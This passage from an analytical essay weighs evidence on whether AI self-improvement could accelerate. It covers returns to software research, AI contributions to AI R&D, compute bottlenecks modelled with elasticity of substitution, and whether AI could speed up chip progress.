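Not all such gains would be available on fixed hardware either. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others showing that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new algorithms help only on bigger machines. In an extreme case, capability would equal compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising algorithmic efficiency to 1,000 then leaves capability at 10,000 until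 someone adds compute.

The real pattern is less extreme, and the fifth row of Forethought's adjustments to r accounts for some of it. The pattern is still a better reason to expect a low ceiling than any general argument from physical limits. A ceiling ten orders of magnitude away would leave room for 33 doublings, but a ceiling one order of magnitude away would leave room for just over three, in which case r would start to fall almost at once.

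### Whether exponential compute buys only linear gains

Thorstad has another objection, which applies even if software efficiency grows quickly. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad points out that it would be strange to say fifty years of Moore's law made computers 33 million times as intelligent. If intelligence grows so much more slowly than the resources behind it, an intelligence explosion would require those resources to grow even faster.

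A January 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) applies the same idea to self-improvement. Chess programs gained rating points at a steady rate for more than thirty years, although both computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially. If designing AI systems is like playing chess, each improvement in a machine's intelligence adds less than the last to its ability to design a successor, and intelligence grows only slightly faster than linearly.

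But the chess rating is a logarithmic scale. A player with 100 more points than an opponent should win 64% of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1. Another 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, and a lead of 1,000 points gives odds of more than 300 to 1. The programs' improvement was exponential when measured in odds. Both scales are valid, but neither measures how much better a machine has become at research.

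Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had. METR's time horizon is now the obvious candidate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives the time horizon of its models as about four minutes in March 2024, 1.5 hours a year later and 12 hours a year after that.

This meets the request as Thorstad worded it, but it doesn't fully answer his objection. Suppose a long task is a series of hours that all have to go well. A system with a 6% chance of failing in any given hour completes 11-hour tasks half the time, and one with a 3% chance completes 23-hour tasks half the time. The time horizon doubles, but one could equally say that the hourly success rate rose from 94% to 97%. Compute also grew exponentially during these years, so the trend does not show what software alone would achieve. Thorstad also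 asked for a reason to think that gains in any such measure produce proportional gains in the ability to design AI, and the time horizon trend doesn't provide one.

METR is cautious about the measure. It reported a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of early 2026, and said this was near the upper end of what its current tasks can measure. Time horizons are also much shorter at 80% reliability than at the usual 50%. Cunningham, who works at METR, and his colleagues call both the time horizon and its main alternative flawed.

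That alternative is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, so exponential growth in compute produces linear growth in the index, as Thorstad would expect, even though the same models improve exponentially on the other scale. The software loop depends on how much additional research each point makes possible. If every point raises research output by the same percentage, linear growth in the index means exponential growth in research output.

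### What AI contributes to AI research

Anthropic has published much evidence on AI self-improvement on fixed hardware, though all of it describes its own work. Whenever the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

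By contrast, AI agents have so far made only small contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. A series of 82 improvements made training 33 times as fast. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two leading contributors and estimated that each 1% speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed, though METR considers this figure very uncertain. METR then let six AI models work on a March 2026 version that people had already optimised heavily.

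The two tests differ mainly in how many easy improvements remain. A researcher can make Anthropic's starting code four times as fast in a working day, whereas two days of work on the speedrun yield about 1%. A 52-fold speed-up therefore shows that AI systems are excellent at finding improvements that can be found quickly. It is much weaker evidence about r, which depends on how hard the next improvement is once the easy ones are gone. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several prominent researchers see AI as picking only the low-hanging fruit.

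AI systems have also done more open-ended work. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97% of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the best the stronger one could do. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment and used 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer well to full-sized models.

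AI systems remain weakest at choosing what to study. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction and asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the improvement over time is more informative than the 64%.

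The effect on overall productivity is harder to judge. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Self-reports deserve some suspicion, because when METR measured experienced programmers' productivity in 2025, it found that AI tools had slowed them down.

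OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. This is perhaps better evidence of these systems' value than any survey. A company short of chips probably wouldn't make that change unless it expected a large benefit, although it may be wrong about the benefit.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine evidence of this kind into a test of whether AI progress could accelerate without any growth in compute or human labour. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. The condition multiplies three quantities:

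returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained per unit of software progress > 1

The first is about 1, as explained above. The third is 4.5 points per doubling of software efficiency, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. The condition therefore holds if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds more than about 15% to research effort (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15). At 15%, doubling software efficiency roughly doubles research effort, and progress continues at the same rate.

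The current figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If their productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff report, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Doubling software efficiency would then increase research by only about 47%, and on fixed hardware each doubling would take roughly 36% longer than the last. To reach the threshold, the 16-point gain would have had to make researchers about ten times as productive.

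Different inputs can put this result above or below the threshold. If the true gain was between 1.4 and 2 times, as in METR's survey, each point added only 2% to 4%. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and AI systems were much less useful at the start. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, which is above the threshold. The estimate of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but they also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold. With the higher figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining.

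The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is thus tentative, because the data are poor. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calculation "very loose" in a research note from METR (2026). They list several reasons why an acceleration might die out but find none overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out an acceleration that is both rapid and long. Forecasters whom METR surveyed in 2025 considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. The median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029.

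The pace of AI progress alone will not settle the matter. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate, and that progress can be fast without self-amplification, for example because human researchers are very productive. Measurements at a single company could also mislead. In the model, if companies learn from each other's improvements, the industry as a whole can cross the threshold for self-amplification while every company on its own remains below it.

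Crossing the threshold might not lead to an explosion either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will speed up some parts of AI development much more than others, and the slower parts will limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Some improvements, such as higher utilisation, also have a low ceiling. AI systems are likely to contribute most where they can check results quickly, as with faster code, and least where a result takes months to confirm, as with a new design for large models. Software progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow to the pace of the work AI cannot yet do.

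## Whether research would run short of compute

AI systems could give a company a thousand times as many researchers without any more chips, but those researchers would all have to share the existing chips for their experiments. This is the most serious objection to self-improvement through software, and it holds if AI labour is a poor substitute for compute. Nobody has reliably measured how well one substitutes for the other, and the best attempt so far produced two opposite results.

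Researchers improve training methods largely by trial and error. They change part of a method, train a model with it and compare the results. These experiments can take up most of a company's research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AI researchers with the same chips could choose their experiments more carefully and stop the failing ones early. But once they had removed the waste, they couldn't go any faster. Progress would then slow, because later improvements take more experiments to find.

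### How far labour can replace compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like a car body and its four wheels, and extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute. The higher σ is, the more easily researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

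research effort = (γ × C^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

C is the compute available for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight of compute, a number between 0 and 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes C^γ × L^(1 − γ).

Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, and compute then stays fixed while labour, L, grows. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and research effort is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/L). As L grows without limit, 0.5/L shrinks to zero and research effort approaches 2, so more or better AI researchers could not more than double the pace of research. The table gives the pace for other values of σ, as a multiple of the starting pace.

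| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 110 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

Differences in σ matter little when the increase in labour is small. Doubling the labour speeds up research by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, and a company would struggle to tell the two apart. Multiplying the labour by a million makes research twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and a thousand times as fast if it is 1. Economists estimate σ from modest changes in labour, but an intelligence explosion involves enormous ones, so an error in σ too small to notice in the data can reverse the forecast.

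The ceiling also depends on the weight given to compute. If companies spend their money sensibly, that weight equals compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts this share at about two-thirds, which lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 8 at a σ of 0.83, and from 4 to just over 2 at a σ of 0.67.

Even without a ceiling, progress may not accelerate, because improvements get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when it would. Their conditions translate into the returns to research, r, as follows:

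- If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates when r is greater than 1, as in the basic model of the software loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, r has to be greater than 1 ÷ (1 − γ). That is 2 with equal weights, and 3 if compute has a weight of two-thirds.
- If σ is below 1, progress keeps accelerating only if it would also accelerate with a fixed team of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

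The second condition is hard to meet. Ho and Whitfill estimate that the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled each year, while OpenAI's spending on compute grew 3.7-fold and its staff 2.3-fold. Weighting the two inputs by their shares of spending gives an r of just under 1, but the threshold is 3. Their higher estimates, based on the number of published papers, also fall short of 3. Forethought's estimate of r was slightly above its threshold, partly because it also counted gains in the capability of models.

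### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ for AI research. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Counting each company once for every year gives only 27 observations. The companies publish little of the necessary information, so much of it is guesswork:

- For labour, Whitfill and Wu used estimates of each company's headcount, which include staff who do no research.
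- For wages, they used the financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI where possible, and otherwise job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the GPUs each company was probably using, per FLOP.
- For research compute, they took Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and divided them by three, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024.

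The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company uses more compute per employee, and σ measures how much more. If the relative price of compute halves, a company with a σ of 0.5 uses 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and one with a σ of 2.58 uses six times as much.

The first version of the calculation gives a σ of 2.58. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies increased their use of it so much that its share of their spending rose, as it would if compute could easily replace labour. The formula works in both directions, so labour could also replace compute, and fixed hardware would impose no ceiling.

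The second version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute. Such experiments have become more expensive. If the price of compute halves while the largest training run grows tenfold, for example, an experiment of that size costs five times as much. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on them, as if they had no alternative. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

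Neither result is solid. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently, the first estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89. This puts it below the dividing line of 1, though they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an estimate of 0.89 would still allow research to become about 330 times as fast, and its margin of error includes 1.

The second estimate has a more basic problem: it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute. The number of large experiments therefore never changes, even though it is one of the two inputs the calculation is meant to compare. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so although the equation explains 98% of the variation in the data, much of that close fit is automatic.

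Whitfill and Wu note, in favour of the second version, that accounting for the size of the largest models changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if compute alone were the right input. But this test is also weak, because training compute appears on both sides.

The question is still open. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a model published a month later, leaves a full account of compute's role to future research. An AI company could settle much of the question by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or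 both.

### Whether experiments can stay small

The two versions give different results because they assume different minimum sizes for a useful experiment. Suppose a company has as much compute for research as it used to train its largest model. It can run one experiment of that size, or a thousand experiments a thousandth as large. AI researchers then make its software ten times as efficient, while its chips stay the same.

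If an experiment only needs to produce a model of a fixed ability, each one now takes a tenth of the compute, and the company can run 10,000. Its supply of experiments then grows along with its supply of AI researchers, so no input is fixed and the ceiling disappears even if σ is low. But if an experiment has to use a thousandth of the compute that goes into the largest model, the company can still run only a thousand, however efficient its software becomes.

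Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that small experiments will often be enough. It points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments the world could run at close to that size has fallen significantly over ten years. If software progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it has not.

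This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, in which σ is close to zero and only very large experiments count. It is weaker evidence against milder versions. AI companies also hired many more researchers during those years, and the extra researchers could have made up for some of the lost experiments. The leading companies may not have lost any experiments, since their own research compute grew faster than the world's supply.

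### Forethought's case that σ is close to 1

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, critics had to use estimates of σ from other industries. Forethought quotes an argument by Epoch AI researchers that uses an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, this value would make research at most five or six times as fast. Economists' estimates of σ generally range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the maximum speed-up between about 2 and 100 times.

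Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research. Economists usually observe only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, while the software loop would change the ratio of labour to compute by many orders of magnitude. The formula has never been tested over such a range. Estimates of σ over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise around a newly abundant input. Forethought thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

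Estimates from factories measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research could also become more capable and think faster. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times. This is a small survey of opinions, but it suggests that better researchers can get much more out of the same chips.

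AI researchers can also save compute by testing ideas on small models, whereas a company that makes washing machines can't test most of its ideas on tiny versions of its factory. Researchers can abandon failing experiments early and rewrite inefficient code. Some improvements to AI need few large experiments, such as better software around a finished model. The software loop can continue through any one of these routes, so Forethought argues that the route least limited by compute should determine σ.

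Forethought rejects the economists' figures mainly because they imply a maximum speed it finds too low. After discussions with AI researchers, it considers a maximum below 10 times the present pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. It concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of compute would do little to slow the first hundredfold or thousandfold increase in labour but could stop the loop later.

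A sceptic can answer that the maximum speed is low, and Forethought accepts that this is a reasonable position. Its own figure comes from imagining what a vast number of excellent researchers could do. That makes it easy to overlook delays that extra researchers can't shorten, such as waiting for an experiment that takes a month to run.

Forethought's final odds are compatible with this view. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year. At the threefold yearly gain that Ho and Whitfill use, this would normally take more than ten years, so research would have to average more than ten times its present speed, and more if improvements get harder to find. Research could not run that fast if σ were 0.67. It could if σ were 0.83 and the weights were equal, but not if compute had a weight of two-thirds,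 because the ceiling would then be only about 8. Smaller explosions would be easier to reach, so some acceleration is more likely.

Epoch AI has since moved closer to Forethought's position. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says it is quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they do all AI research, and that the bottlenecks "don't clearly seem strong enough" to prevent this. It gives no new estimate of σ.

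### Whether past progress depended on growing compute

The history of AI software provides a separate test. If most past improvements worked only because computing power kept growing, the software loop might stall on fixed hardware no matter how many researchers it had. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined what could account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

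Researchers trained a small, modern language model and replaced individual parts with older versions to measure how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most replacements increased the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested improvements since 2012 reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate savings gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, and combining the results of separate studies exaggerates progress.

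They then trained models of several sizes to see whether the savings depended on scale. Most did not, and the main exception was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute used in typical notable models of 2023 gives early transformers a 352-fold advantage.

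A second improvement that depends on scale was a better division of compute between model size and the amount of training text, which cut the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels. The two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. For a training run of 10^16 FLOP, tiny by current standards, they estimate that algorithms may have improved only 20-fold over the whole period, compared with the 32-fold gain they attribute to a decade of Moore's law.

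This changes what a steady rise in software efficiency means. Suppose a company adopted transformers in 2017, invented nothing afterwards and bought more chips every year. Compared with an LSTM trained on the same chips, its models would seem to become more efficient each year, although its software had not changed. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of growing models improves 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. They conclude that limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress too.

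The evidence has large gaps. The models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling up LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the difference. The reconstruction leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained and excludes reinforcement learning and other advances since 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, tested statistically whether newer algorithms gain more from scale and found the effect negligible. But it compared published models that differ in many ways at once. Controlled experiments are better suited to detecting such an effect, so the later experimental finding deserves more weight, at least for the move to transformers.

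Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, a software loop on fixed hardware would start with the largest computers ever built. An algorithm that is useful only at that scale would deliver its full benefit there as soon as someone found it. The benefit would no longer grow automatically, as it does when computers get larger.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason for caution. Companies may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they expected to own larger computers and looked for methods to suit them. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that get more out of the same chips, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Economists call this response to incentives directed technical change. The argument is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

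Finding a new algorithm may itself take a lot of compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), which describes research by a University of Chicago team, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to discover and confirm. Gundlach and colleagues add that such improvements can look modest in small experiments, so researchers may miss them. This supports the view that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models.

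Yet Gundlach and colleagues' own work is a partial counterexample. They detected the transformer's growing advantage by comparing trends across models of several sizes, all thousands of times smaller than today's largest. They already knew which change to test, so their task was much easier. AI researchers would have to find the one promising idea among thousands, but they could run the same kind of small-scale test on each.

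### What growing compute adds

A chip supply that grows at a steady rate does not directly make an explosion in software more likely. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year and software efficiency triples, effective compute grows 7.5-fold every year, which is extremely fast but steady. Progress accelerates only if the growth rate of software efficiency or compute increases.

Growing compute matters more if research depends on experiments. When σ is below 1 and AI labour is abundant, the amount of research depends almost entirely on compute, and software progress settles at a rate set by the hardware:

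growth rate of software efficiency = r × growth rate of compute

The growth rates here are logarithmic. If r is 1 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency can also grow 2.5-fold a year, so effective compute grows about sixfold. If compute grows by only 20% a year, software efficiency eventually does too, and effective compute grows by 44%. If hardware is fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency gradually falls towards zero, unless more efficient software also reduces the compute that the necessary experiments use.

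## Whether AI could speed up hardware progress

AI systems that do chip research could probably restart much of the progress in hardware, but it would take years. Judging by the history of Moore's law, research on chips has higher returns than research on AI software, so a loop in which AI improves its own chips could accelerate. But each round requires factories to make the new chips, which slows the loop, and the present type of chip may reach its limits before the loop produces much improvement. The fifth premise of the sceptical argument, that AI cannot restart hardware progress in time, is therefore strong over two or three years but weak over ten or twenty.

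### Better tools and faster researchers

Chip engineers have used computers for decades, so in a sense computers already help to design their successors. *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a thought experiment to test how much this matters. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or were given computers from 2018 that they could use but not take apart. Yudkowsky guessed that if chips normally took 18 months to double in performance, the old computers might stretch this to only 19 months and the new ones might shorten it to only 17. He thought Intel spent little on computers compared with salaries and factories, and that computer speed did not limit its research.

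A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on hardware from 1998. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could link many old machines together at a cost it would hardly notice, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be difficult. Another reader thought the real difficulty was getting smaller circuits to work reliably. None of them claimed to work at Intel, so these are guesses. Doubling every 18 months for ten years makes computers about a hundred times as fast, but even the sceptical reader did not suggest that this would speed up chip research a hundredfold.

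Yudkowsky then supposed instead that the engineers were software running on the chips they design, so a chip twice as fast would let them think twice as fast. The first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings would take 36 months in total. With chips from six doublings in the future, the engineers would work 64 times as fast. He compared the human engineers to someone who buys a bond and spends the interest, and the software engineers to someone who reinvests it.

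He did not consider this scenario realistic, partly because he expected smarter minds to matter more than faster ones, but it is still a useful test for claims about AI in chip design. An AI system that saves an engineer a week of work is a better tool, but the feedback loop closes only when AI systems do most of the research, so that better chips directly increase the amount of research.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in the discussion that even a closed loop may not accelerate. Whether it does depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

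### What Moore's law cost in research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, a 2017 working paper published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) provides the best evidence on how much research chip progress requires. It divides the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each doubling therefore took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

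Thorstad treats Moore's law as a prime example of falling research productivity, which he considers a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion. In his view, only an astronomical increase in labour and capital kept Moore's law going. He also uses this increase to challenge Bostrom, who had inferred from Moore's law that machines become easier to improve as they become more capable. Bostrom assumed that capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant research effort, but the inference fails because effort rose steeply.

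Thorstad is right about Bostrom, but the same figures imply very high returns to research. In 43 years density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. In annual terms:

r = growth of density ÷ growth of research effort = 35% ÷ 6.8% ≈ 5

These are continuous growth rates, so 35% a year means a doubling every two years. An r of 5 is far above 1, the value at which a closed loop begins to accelerate. The same method gives an r of 0.3 for the American economy as a whole and 0.1 to 0.2 for corn yields. Bloom and colleagues explain that the productivity of chip research fell quickly because research effort grew so quickly, and that diminishing returns were much weaker than in the wider economy. Research effort grew because companies wanted better chips enough to keep paying for more researchers.

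In his example, Yudkowsky assumed that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If r is 5, each takes 15% more work than the last. A fixed group of researchers running on their own chips would then need 18 months for the first doubling, 10.3 for the second and 5.9 for the third. The whole series would add up to 42 months instead of 36, so the growing difficulty of research would delay this hypothetical explosion by only six months.

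The example also shows that the formula leaves out the time needed to manufacture chips. After the first ten doublings, the next ten would take about five days in total, and no factory could make even one new generation of chips in that time.

The value of r depends on which research counts as chip research. The table lists several of Bloom and colleagues' measures of effort and the r each implies.

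| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18× | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Only the share that matches each company's semiconductor patents | 8× | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| A broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26× | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347× | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The last row exaggerates the growth in effort, because Intel did less than 1% of the industry's research in 1971. It still implies an r well above 1.

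The estimated fall in research productivity also depends on what counts as an idea, as Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises transistor density by a fixed percentage. If an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, the productivity of chip research rose about 64,000-fold over the same period. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly calls it unsurprising that doubling density takes more researchers now that chips are 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s.

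Guzey and colleagues also doubt the 18-fold rise in effort. Bloom and colleagues themselves found that leaving out research on other products reduces it to eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half the remaining semiconductor research had nothing to do with density, that the most talented people had moved into software, and that ageing companies had become more bureaucratic. Under these assumptions, a doubling took half as much effective research in 2014 as in 1971. They offer the calculation only to show that the estimate depends heavily on its assumptions, and don't believe that the research needed really fell.

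Neither criticism supports the case against an explosion. Calculating r means comparing doublings of density with doublings of effort, which doesn't require defining an idea. If effort rose less than 18-fold, r was higher than 5.

### Why the old returns may not last

A more worrying error, in the opposite direction, is that Bloom and colleagues did not count the costs of discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that helped chipmakers. They reasoned that such help would make chip research look more productive, so it could not explain the decline they found. But it also means r is too high as a measure of what chip research achieves by itself. AI systems that took over the work of chip companies would have to make the outside discoveries too or wait for others to make them.

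Chip research also expanded gradually over four decades. AI could multiply the number of researchers within months, and many of them would work on the same ideas. Bloom and colleagues test how their results change if research output rises only with the 3/4 power of the number of researchers. On that assumption, a thousand times as many researchers do 178 times as much useful work. This slows the feedback loop considerably but does not prevent acceleration, because each doubling of the workforce still increases progress by more than the growing difficulty of research reduces it.

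The most important doubt is whether r stays high near physical limits. Bloom and colleagues' data end in 2014, before growth in density slowed to about 14% a year in the late 2010s. If research effort kept growing at about 7% a year, that slower growth implies an r of about 2. TSMC's plans for its A14 node would put r at about 0.9, just below the threshold. The true values could be lower, because chip companies may have increased their research faster than before.

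Density is a poor measure of progress in AI chips, however. Performance per dollar rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, mostly because of better designs. On this measure, r is above 1 unless research effort grew at least as fast. It may have, since Nvidia and its competitors have been expanding quickly, but the comparison suggests that research on chip design still has higher returns than research on smaller transistors.

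Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough note from Forethought, make the most explicit estimate for AI systems. They also start with an r of about 5, based on calculations per dollar instead of density, and adjust it in several steps:

- AI would replace only human thinking, which they assume makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. This lowers r to 3.
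- Better chips also let developers train more capable models, which roughly doubles r to 6.
- The easiest improvements will be gone by the time AI takes over, so they reduce r to about 4.
- They lower it again, by an amount they do not give, because many experts think the present technology is approaching fundamental limits.

They conclude that r is "comfortably above 1" and estimate about a 65% chance that the chip-technology loop would accelerate by itself, compared with about 50% for the software loop.

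The second step is as uncertain as it was in Forethought's estimate for software. But leaving it out only reduces r from 4 to 2, which is still above the threshold, whereas leaving it out of the software estimate reduced r to about 0.6. In this respect, the case for acceleration is stronger for chips than for software.

The first step is weaker because it assumes that extra researchers can largely make up for a shortage of laboratories and trial wafers. If they can't, chip research has the same problem as AI research on a fixed supply of compute. Suppose thinking has a weight of 60% and equipment 40%, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Unlimited AI researchers working with today's equipment could then make chip research at most 2.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.4). Davidson and colleagues don't estimate this elasticity, though it could matter more than all their other adjustments.

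### What AI has done in chip design

AI has so far given chip engineers better tools but has not improved hardware on its own. In the best-known case, Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2021 that a reinforcement-learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip within hours, and that its layouts were at least as good as those of human engineers. Google used the method for its own AI chips.

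A team at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce Google's work and found that older methods often produced better layouts. Google replied that the team had given the system too little computing power and had not first trained it on other chips, as Google's researchers had. The dispute was about whether AI was better than existing software at one step of chip design, so even a clear win for Google would be weak evidence of how fast AI could improve chips as a whole.

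In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests select the best ones. It found unnecessary bits in a circuit that multiplies matrices, and Google's engineers accepted the simpler circuit for a future chip. It also sped up a kernel that Google uses to train its Gemini models. By Google's own measurement, this shortened the models' training by about 1%, but the gain came from software running on existing chips. The simpler circuit is closer to what the chip-technology loop requires, but it is one small change to a design that people had made.

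Investors expect much more. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on chip layouts, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to build AI that designs the chips AI runs on, and soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars. The funding shows confidence in the founders and their plan, but evidence that the loop works would be a shorter time between chip generations, or the same progress from fewer engineers.

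The roadmaps from TSMC and imec show no sign yet that AI is speeding up hardware progress. TSMC and imec may have made these roadmaps before they had capable AI systems, so the roadmaps are weak evidence about what AI will do in the 2030s. But they are some evidence that AI has not already sped up transistor research much.

### Delays that thinking cannot remove

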